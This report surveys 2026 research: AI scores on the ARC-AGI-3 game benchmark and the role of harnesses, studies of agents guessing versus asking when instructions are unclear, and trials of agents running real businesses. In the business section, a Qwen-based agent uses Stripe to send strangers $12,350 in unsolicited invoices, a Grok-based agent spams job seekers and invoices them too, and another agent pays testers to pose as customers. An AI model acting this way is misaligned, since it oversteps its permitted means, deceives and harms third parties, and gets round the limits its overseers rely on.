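| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness for two of these entries is inferred, because the list in ARC Prize's *Results* doesn't name it. Claude Opus 5's 30.16% dates from before ARC Prize began reporting two harnesses, so it probably comes from the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 is listed at 97.7%, but Faisal reports 81.2% on the standard harness, so the higher figure must come from the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1% in November, also with no harness named.

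GPT-6.2 Astra is 11 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, although it appears slightly ahead in the list.

GPT-6 Astra's result surprised the test's makers, who had expected before the launch that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

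The AI system's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt. Chollet's definition doesn't specify which resource an efficient learner should save. ARC Prize chose to count actions, reasoning that they reflect how much experience of a game the player needed. This measure leaves out the cost of computing and everything the model learned in training.

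The competition results of 4 December come from systems that run offline on limited hardware, using harnesses the entrants designed. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that nobody claimed the track's $700,000 grand prize. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed the 85% mark that ARC Prize had set for its top award.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol's poor July score. In spring, ARC Prize had studied 160 runs by two earlier models that scored below 1%. It attributed their scores to recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI also found that its model looked confused, but traced much of the confusion to the harness.

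The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose on its twelfth move the model infers that stepping on a blue tile opens a gate. On the thirteenth, its context still contains the step and any brief note it left, but not the reasoning that connected the tile to the gate, so it has to work out the game again at each turn. The "retained reasoning" setting keeps the earlier reasoning in the context.

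The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 frames. What the model had learned on the first level could be gone by the third. "Compaction" instead replaces the old messages with a summary.

With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. These figures are not comparable with the 7.78% in the table, which comes from the semi-private games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

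Other harnesses go beyond memory and have the model write the rules of a game as a program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early version, in which the agent writes Python code that predicts what each action will do. The agent runs the code on all the moves so far and corrects it if the predictions differ from the frames that appeared. It also tries to simplify the code, since a short rule that explains every observation is more likely to hold on the next level than a long list of special cases. It then uses the program to search for a winning sequence of moves before making a move in the game.

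This method suits the scoring rule well because ARC Prize counts only actions in the game itself. An agent can try ten thousand routes in its own program, and none of those tries count. The human testers had to plan in their heads.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a harness called Schema takes this approach. It scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) gives 1.5% as the best official score at the end of June, also by Claude Opus 4.8 but on a different set of games. When Schema's first model scored below 80 on a game, a second model played it again and the better score counted, which raised Schema's result a little.

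Such elaborate systems may not be necessary. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won first prize in the 2026 paper competition, simply gave a model the full record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code. The makers of Strands Agents, a software kit that uses a similar method, cite research in which it used between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens that Schema and another specialised harness needed to reach similar scores.

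### Whether the credit belongs to the model

GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from the adapter, so it matters whether the adapter supplied some of the intelligence or only let the model use its own.

The adapter gives the model access to its own earlier thoughts, as human players have to theirs, and contains nothing about the games. OpenAI trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard harness tests them under conditions that are rare in actual use. Memory alone was not enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings. Most of the remaining rise must be due to the newer model, though the exact share is uncertain because the sets of games differ.

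The main counterargument is that deciding what to remember is part of intelligence. The standard harness lets a model choose what to write in its notes, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. GPT-6 Astra wrote very good notes. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for the next steps of a plan. It still lost more than a third of its score when it had to depend on its notes. The adapter also preserves reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read, so outsiders can't check what the model carried from one move to the next.

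GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings partly support both sides. Its score on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned before each move, but with the adapter it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The model evidently could solve the games, but on the standard harness it had to reason a great deal to make up for lost context, and only partly succeeded.

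The adapter scores seem to be the fairer evidence for the claim that AI handles novelty poorly. A general memory feature gives the model no information about how an unfamiliar game works, but a harness containing people's strategies for these particular games would. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University helped only where its designers' ideas fit the game. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it.

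Even without the adapter, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard harness, eight months after the best model scored 0.51%.

A more serious doubt is that a company could generate thousands of imitations of the 25 games ARC Prize has made public and train a model on them, as ARC Prize believes happened with the grid puzzles. The private games would still have new rules, but exploring an unexplained game on a 64 × 64 grid would be a familiar kind of task. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't see what a company trained on. Its published results therefore establish that the best systems can learn the rules of a new game very quickly. They are weaker evidence of how systems handle a kind of problem they haven't seen before, which the March scores came closer to measuring.

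### The gap in smaller models

Smaller and cheaper models have done much worse on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness for any of these ARC-AGI-3 scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3, though it is only two points ahead of Inkling 2 Small on ARC-AGI-2.

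A good score on unfamiliar puzzles with worked examples doesn't predict a good score on unfamiliar games. One possible reason is that the puzzles have become somewhat familiar. Another is that in a game, a player must collect its own evidence over many moves, and an early mistake about the rules can spoil everything that follows.

The scoring rule exaggerates the gap somewhat. If all games had five levels, a system could score 2.5% by completing only the first level of three games in every eight, in as many actions as people take. It could also score 2.5% by completing the first three levels of every game in four times as many actions as people take. The second system would have learned far more about the games, but both would get the same total score.

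A good harness can also get much more out of a modest model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open model that Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult after its context has filled up. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many small design and training choices rather than any single component. Some of those choices were specific to this test, so the score doesn't show that the same model would adapt as well to other problems.

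### What the games leave untested

ARC Prize doesn't regard the 99.9% score as proof of general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and closed goals, which the real world often lacks.

Goal-setting has a limited meaning in ARC-AGI-3 games. The player has to find a goal that a designer built in, and the level ends when the player reaches it. In that respect, each game is a checkable task, much like the open conjectures that AI has recently proved. A scientist who chooses what to work on has no hidden target to find, and may wait years to learn whether the choice was a good one.

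The games don't call for new concepts either. The designers restricted them to concepts people acquire without schooling, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things act on purpose. A player may have to discover that two blocks repel each other, but already knows what a block is and what it means to push one. The difficulty comes from combining such ideas in an unfamiliar way. Leading systems can now do that, but it is a lesser achievement than inventing a new concept, as mathematicians did with negative numbers.

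ARC Prize calls this the "invention gap". Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will contain tasks that require new ideas, and that the foundation hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. It will be hard to design because the efficiency formula relies on every game having a winning state and a human baseline, and an invention has no obvious equivalent of either. A test could set a measurable target that nobody knows how to reach. This would leave room for new methods, but the designers would still have chosen the problem.

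Research ideas are hard to score for a similar reason. A proposal can look original on paper but fail in practice, so the reliable test is to run the experiment. This is slow and can itself go wrong, as GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch AI did.

ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions, but they can settle every question about a game by experimenting, so it isn't really a test of ambiguity. Experimenting can't settle what an office request with two possible meanings was supposed to mean. If a booking request could refer to either of two rooms, an agent could try every button in the booking software and still not know which one the sender had in mind.

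## How AI systems handle unclear or incomplete instructions

An agent that can't work out what an instruction means has to guess or ask, and the agents researchers tested in 2026 guessed too often. On one set of tasks, removing one or two details from the instructions cut the success rates of five leading models by more than half, and the models recovered only part of that loss when they could ask a user. Experiments on small models suggest that training causes much of this problem and could fix much of it.

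### Ambiguity and missing information

Suppose someone tells an agent to count the lines in a file of visitors' names and save the number. The instruction would be ambiguous if it instead asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, because a line count, a list of frequent visitors and a paragraph of prose would all be reasonable. It would be missing information if it named the file without indicating what to do with it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a line-counting task in both ways.

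An agent given an ambiguous instruction can list the possible readings and ask which one is right. If information is missing, there may be no readings to list, and the agent has to find the information. But ambiguity can be harder to notice than missing information, because the instruction looks complete. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident but wrong assumptions. They suggest that deleting a detail may make the gap easier to recognise.

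Instructions can also contradict themselves. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), includes a task that asks for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

### Noticing, guessing, looking and asking

An agent has to notice that something is missing from its instructions before it can address the gap. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models from 2025 or earlier 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged the majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. But the models nearly always answered when given only the question. Even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

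The models were probably less able to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones than the paper's title implies, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones without distinguishing the two.

Many gaps in instructions only appear once the work has started. An agent asked to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database may find that the database lists durations but nobody has defined "quick". Trinh and colleagues built 300 tasks with several such gaps in each. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the instruction. It solved 90.7% of these database tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%.

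AI models don't always request missing information, even when they detect that they need it. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models mostly failed earlier, by acting on wrong beliefs without any sign of doubt.

An agent can look up a missing detail if it is recorded somewhere, for example by checking the calendar to see which room a team usually books. It can't do this when only the user knows the detail. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took questions for research agents, which search the web and write long reports, and removed details such as the country or period, or replaced technical terms with everyday words. The three agents they tested then searched more widely and found more new documents, but they could not learn from any document which country the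 user had in mind. Their reports met fewer of the user's needs. The citations still supported the claims about as well as before, so a user could easily mistake such a report for a good one.

In most of these runs, the agents showed no sign of recognising the gap. When they recognised it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Runs with a stated assumption often lost more quality than runs without one, perhaps because agents only recognised the worst gaps.

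Asking questions can also fail if it is done badly. Pu and colleagues found that agents' most common fault was bundling several questions into one. Agents also asked about things they could have worked out themselves, or stopped asking too soon.

### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking, which includes the interruption and the delay. Suppose "the usual room" means Room 7 with probability 0.7 and Room 4 with probability 0.3. The right booking is worth +10 and the wrong one −10. If the agent books Room 7 without asking, the expected value is

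0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

If it asks and gets a correct answer, the value is 10 minus the cost of asking. Asking therefore pays if it costs less than 6. More generally, if the likelier reading has probability p, a correct result is worth V and a mistake costs L, asking pays when

cost of asking < (1 − p)(V + L)

If the agent is 99% sure, a question is worth at most 0.2, so it should book the room without asking. If the loss from a mistake would be 100 because the meeting is with the firm's biggest client, a question is worth up to 33.

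The rule also explains why an agent should usually look for the answer before asking the user. If a quick search of the calendar raises the probability of Room 7 from 0.7 to 0.95, a question is worth at most 1, and the agent doesn't need to ask. An overconfident agent skips questions it should ask. If it puts the probability at 0.95 when it is really 0.7, it will skip a question whose answer is worth 6, even though the interruption subtracts only 3. A vague question is also worth less. If it gets a useful reply only half the time, and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, the question is worth 3 instead of 6.

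### How much asking recovers

Pu and colleagues measured these losses in February 2026. They started with tasks that agents could do, or largely do, from clear instructions. A language model marked the removable details in each instruction, sorted them into goals, constraints, inputs and context, and scored how essential each detail was and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two details from each instruction and ran agents on the altered versions. They discarded versions that described a different but valid task. For example, "Find me all users" is a clear request even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

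This left 285 altered instructions from three benchmarks. Some agents also had a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model given the deleted details. The table shows results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of software tool use. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full instruction | Details removed | Details removed, user available | Attempts with a question |
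|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The size of the drop depends a lot on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that three of these models had already solved, so those models start at 100%. They also chose half of the altered instructions because agents always failed on them. Ordinary office requests may lower performance much less. The recovery is more informative, because the models regained only 43% to 67% of the lost performance even though a user who knew every missing detail was available.

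Asking clarifying questions helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. It added only four to seven percentage points on simulated office work. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A single sentence describing the user changed how often a model asked questions. Over 300 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The 124 questions to the executive raised its average progress on the tasks by 17 points, while the additional 142 to the supervisor raised it by only about nine more. So the model asked more selectively when its questions were a greater burden on the user, as the rule recommends.

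### Missing information compared with ambiguity

LHAW tests instructions with missing information, but not instructions with several valid readings. Huang and colleagues compared both kinds in October 2026 using 48 tasks, each with a full version and six altered ones. The alterations made the goal, the background (such as which data source to use) or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3.

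A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and broke none of the original constraints. With full instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers also estimated what would have happened if someone had. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted that agent's average result on the full instruction.

| What was unclear | Ambiguous | Missing | Ambiguous, estimate with replies | Missing, estimate with replies |
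|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 31.6% | 36.6% |
| Background | 27.8% | 19.4% | 34.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 3.2% |

Missing information did more harm than ambiguity in all three cases, but two of the results need careful interpretation. Agents received no replies to their questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal counted as a failure. With replies, agents are estimated to do better with missing goals than with ambiguous ones, probably because an instruction with no goal is easier to recognise as incomplete. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question would get the agent everything it needed.

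The success rate was zero when constraints were missing, partly because of how the test was designed. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, about the same share as with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule that the instructions had left out. A person might well have broken it too. Still, agents seldom asked what they were allowed to do, so the estimated success rate was only 3.2% even when their questions were answered.

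Unclear background information mainly led agents to waste effort. They used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with full instructions, possibly because they were comparing potential data sources, and still succeeded much less often.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models on clear instructions but the two lowest on unclear ones. Skill on well-defined tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle a vague request. The harness also made a difference, as agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of unclear runs in NullClaw but in only 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses.

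### When agents ask

An answer is worth less if it comes late. If an agent is preparing a quarterly report and the user meant fiscal quarters, a question at the second step could save thirty steps spent on the wrong table. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. If half of them do, an answer that was worth 6 at the start is now worth at most 3.

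To measure the effect of timing, the researchers took 84 of LHAW's altered instructions and supplied the missing detail 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task. On MCP-Atlas, when the instructions omitted the goal, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they never received it and 80% if they had it from the start. They succeeded 78% of the time if it arrived at the 10% point, 50% at the 30% point and 39% at the 70% point. Supplying missing details about inputs still helped somewhat until about halfway through the task.

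The steep curve for goals comes from only 18 combinations of task and model, and it doesn't appear on other benchmarks. On coding tasks, learning the goal at the 90% point still raised success from 46% to 71%. On office tasks, the timing made no reliable difference.

The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions of office tasks per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. That is late for a question about the goal, though asking late may have done little harm on these office tasks.

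These ask rates depend on the setup as well as the model. On tasks from the same office benchmark, Pu and colleagues recorded rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for the same three models. The models ranked in the same order, but Gemini 3 Flash evidently can ask questions. Asking more questions also didn't mean succeeding more often. In the timing study, Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%.

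### Results for newer models

The models in LHAW and the timing study are now about a year old. The strongest later evidence comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models in October on 100 software projects, each based on a real freelance job on Upwork that had paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client until it chooses to stop, then builds the software without further help.

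The models delivered working software far more often after asking the client questions. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 6% of projects without contact with the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% with the complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between no contact and complete requirements for Luna and 52% for GLM, similar to the recovery in LHAW.

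Stronger models did better. After asking questions, GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the projects, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. In a separate quiz on what the client wanted, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 71.8%. The researchers didn't run GPT-6 Astra with complete requirements, so it is unclear how many of its 33 failures came from poor questions rather than poor programming. Depending on the model, agents still gave wrong answers on 2.8–6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

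Every agent in SWE-Clar was instructed to clarify the requirements first, so the results show that newer models are fairly good at asking when told to, but not that they would ask without being told. AM-Bench included no such instruction, and GPT-5.6 models from the same year did badly on it.

Asking good questions doesn't guarantee that an AI agent will build good software. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents build whole programs from vague requirements. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower overall. The best model scored 38.2%.

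### Why training may favour guessing

Training a model on automatically checked answers can discourage it from asking clarifying questions. Suppose a model makes four attempts at booking "the usual room", and the checking script accepts only Room 7. Two attempts guess Room 7, one guesses Room 4, and one asks which room the user means. The training environment has no user to reply, so the attempt that asks ends without a booking. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the usual formula gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training discourages asking the question as much as booking the wrong room.

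This follows from the arithmetic for any training environment of this type. Trinh and colleagues point out that popular coding benchmarks are similar because they give complete instructions and score only the result, so a lucky guess scores as well as a careful question. The leading companies' training may include enough of these environments to explain how their models behave, but this is a conjecture.

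Su and Cardie also conjecture that human raters prefer direct answers over clarifying questions, and so train models not to express uncertainty. This is plausible, but they tested finished models and didn't vary the training. Testing it directly would require training the same model with different rewards and comparing how often each version asks for clarification.

### Training a model to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) ran such a test in September, using a method called CIGAsk, and reported it in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* They trained small open models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about financial tables. GPT-4o played the user and was given the intended meaning of each question. One question, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", was ambiguous because the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019.

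The ordinary reward depends on how closely the final answer matches the correct one. CIGAsk adds a reward for how the model asks, based on how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it:

gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3, for a reward of about 0.42. A question that brings no useful reply earns nothing. In the example, one model's question, "Could you provide more context?", brought only a restatement of the user's original question, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model's question, "Which period are you asking about?", established that the user meant the end of 2019, and the model answered correctly.

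CIGAsk also uses a reward to teach the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear question directly. The researchers trained versions with and without each reward. The score in the table, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much the final answer overlaps with the correct one.

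| Rewards added to the one for correct answers | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| How to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| When to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When rewarded only for correct answers, the model rarely asked the user questions, even though the user was helpful and asking would have improved its answers. This is probably because the model almost never asked before this training, so there were few good questions to reinforce. This is the best evidence that ordinary training can leave a model guessing, though it comes from a very small model.

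Prompting did not substitute for training. When a model without that training could choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

The trained model still asked for clarification too often. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, roughly six in ten of its requests for clarification were about questions that were already clear. On two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification only 5.6% and 9.4% of the time, and its answers were about as accurate as the original model's.

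Other experiments also suggest that training can improve how models handle unclear instructions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions that addressed a real gap in the instructions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It got better at asking questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, so it hadn't simply memorised which database terms tend to be unclear. A model trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of all cases.

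AI systems' reluctance to ask clarifying questions looks mostly like a product of training, because it disappears when developers change the reward. It is less certain that large models can learn to reliably tell clear instructions from unclear ones. CIGAsk needs people to label each training question as ambiguous or clear, and a cooperative simulated user who knows the answer. Real requests have no labels, and real users are sometimes unsure what they want. Even a better-trained model would need to be told a fact that only someone else knows, as a human assistant would.

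### Whether people do any better

One objection is that people also guess. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a building game in which one player sees the target structure and tells the other what to build. The builders hardly ever asked about ambiguous words such as "that" or "the previous one". The language models asked about such words more often than people did. People more often asked about the task itself, for example "both sides or just this one?"

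In this game, guessing was usually sensible because the partner was watching and a wrong guess wasted a few seconds. When one builder misunderstood "the previous one", the partner corrected the mistake at once, and the builder made a change and asked "like that?". In the room example, if the penalty for a mistake is 1 instead of 10, a question is worth at most 3.3 instead of 6. An agent that works alone for an hour has nobody to correct it after the first wrong step, so the fact that people guess in conversation does little to justify guessing in unsupervised work.

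The objection does expose a weakness in the evidence, because LHAW and AM-Bench compare agents with one another and not with people. They show that unclear instructions make agents perform much worse, but not that a human assistant would have been affected less.

An assistant that keeps asking questions is useless, so good tests penalize unnecessary questions. Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps an agent asks about and the share of its questions that are relevant into one score. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%. In the CIGAsk experiments, forcing an untrained model to ask about everything lowered its score from 0.312 to 0.177.

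An agent can reduce interruptions by asking its questions early and all at once. In the real conversations behind SWE-Clar, Li, Wang and colleagues found that on average 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first message came up in the first quarter of the exchange. But an agent can't ask everything in its first message because it finds most of the gaps only after it has started work, as Claude's results on the database tasks show.

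## Open-ended work: AI agents running businesses

Nobody can give an agent complete instructions for running a business, because nobody knows in advance what will sell. The leading AI agents can now build a website, open supplier accounts and hire staff, but when researchers gave them real money in 2026, the agents usually lost it. The losses were due partly to the agents' own mistakes and partly to websites that block automated users, poor memory software and very short tests.

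### Why a business is a hard test

The goal of a business is clear: to make a profit. The steps to get there are much less clear, and the bank balance is a slow and noisy signal of which ones worked.

Suppose an agent sells a product that earns $60 per order, and it pays $2 for each visitor an advertisement brings to its website. It breaks even if about 3.3% of visitors (2/60) buy, so it makes money at 4% and loses money at 2%. After 100 visitors, who cost $200, the agent should expect four orders at the 4% rate and two at the 2% rate. But by chance alone, a business with the 4% rate gets two orders or fewer about 23% of the time, and one with the 2% rate gets four or more about 14% of the time. So an agent with $1,000 can spend a fifth of it and still not know whether to continue.

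Other people also react to what the agent does. Customers ask for discounts, rivals lower their prices and email providers block senders they distrust. Some mistakes are permanent. A failed attempt at a proof wastes only computing time, but an agent can't unsend an email, and it rarely gets back the money it spent on the wrong inventory. Early errors can also compound over a long task.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

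The most recent large trial comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents had to think of their own products, deliver within 24 hours and offer easy refunds. They could not contact strangers to make sales, or sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

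All 15 businesses lost money. The averages in this table are based on the sales and loss that Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists for each business. The revenue figures are from Faisal.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
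| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, and spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that had left all its money in the bank would have beaten every business in the trial. Andon Labs joked that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought Astra had reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

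Claude was the only model that sold steadily, but it spent more than it earned. Its revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,711, or $155 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. The business with the most revenue in the trial, which printed funeral programmes at short notice, also lost the most. It took in $338 from two sales and lost $503.

All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that 1.7% of people who clicked on Claude's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Claude had reached 4% with the same spending, it would have made about 26 sales and lost about $14 per business, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to deliver. By this measure, it was not very far from breaking even. Andon Labs also concludes the models are getting close to running a profitable business, though the published losses leave out the cost of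 running the models.

Seventy-seven hours is too short to show whether a new business will succeed. A business has setup costs and no returning customers when it starts, so a lack of profit by the fourth day is little evidence that it has failed. The trial also ran just before Christmas, which affects what people buy.

The ranking is also uncertain because there were so few sales. Astra spent about $325 on advertising. At Claude's rate of one sale per $155, that spending would produce about two sales on average, and none about one time in eight. Astra's lack of sales is therefore only weak evidence that its products were less attractive than Claude's. The trial provides better evidence of how the agents behaved than of how they rank.

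### Trials with fewer rules

Bottleneck Labs, another group that tests agents with real money, gave its agents more freedom and got worse behaviour. The group's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a trial in which one agent was given $350, an unlocked computer and 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app with 61 users. The agent made several sensible changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. Bot detection kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from advertising with Apple and Meta.

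The agent then ordered a $99.50 campaign from a user-testing service to raise the number of users. It asked for 50 testers and gave them an incentive to buy the app, in effect paying people to be its customers. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free. The app ended with 66 users and no new revenue.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a second trial, in which seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's public code for a fee. When email providers limited its messages, it noticed that the payment company Stripe emails invoices itself, so it used Stripe to send strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. In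 its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". An agent running on Grok 4.5 repeatedly emailed job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a public forum, then also invoiced people for work they had not ordered, on a smaller scale. The researchers stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

The seven businesses had only 11 genuine visitors between them, so their zero revenue doesn't show whether people would have wanted the products. If 1.7% of those visitors had bought something, as with Claude's advertisements in the Andon Labs trial, the expected number of sales would have been about 0.2.

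### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs has also run businesses for months instead of days. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which initially ran on Google's Gemini. People make the coffee, and the agent manages nearly everything else. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. The agent did these fairly long, multi-step tasks well.

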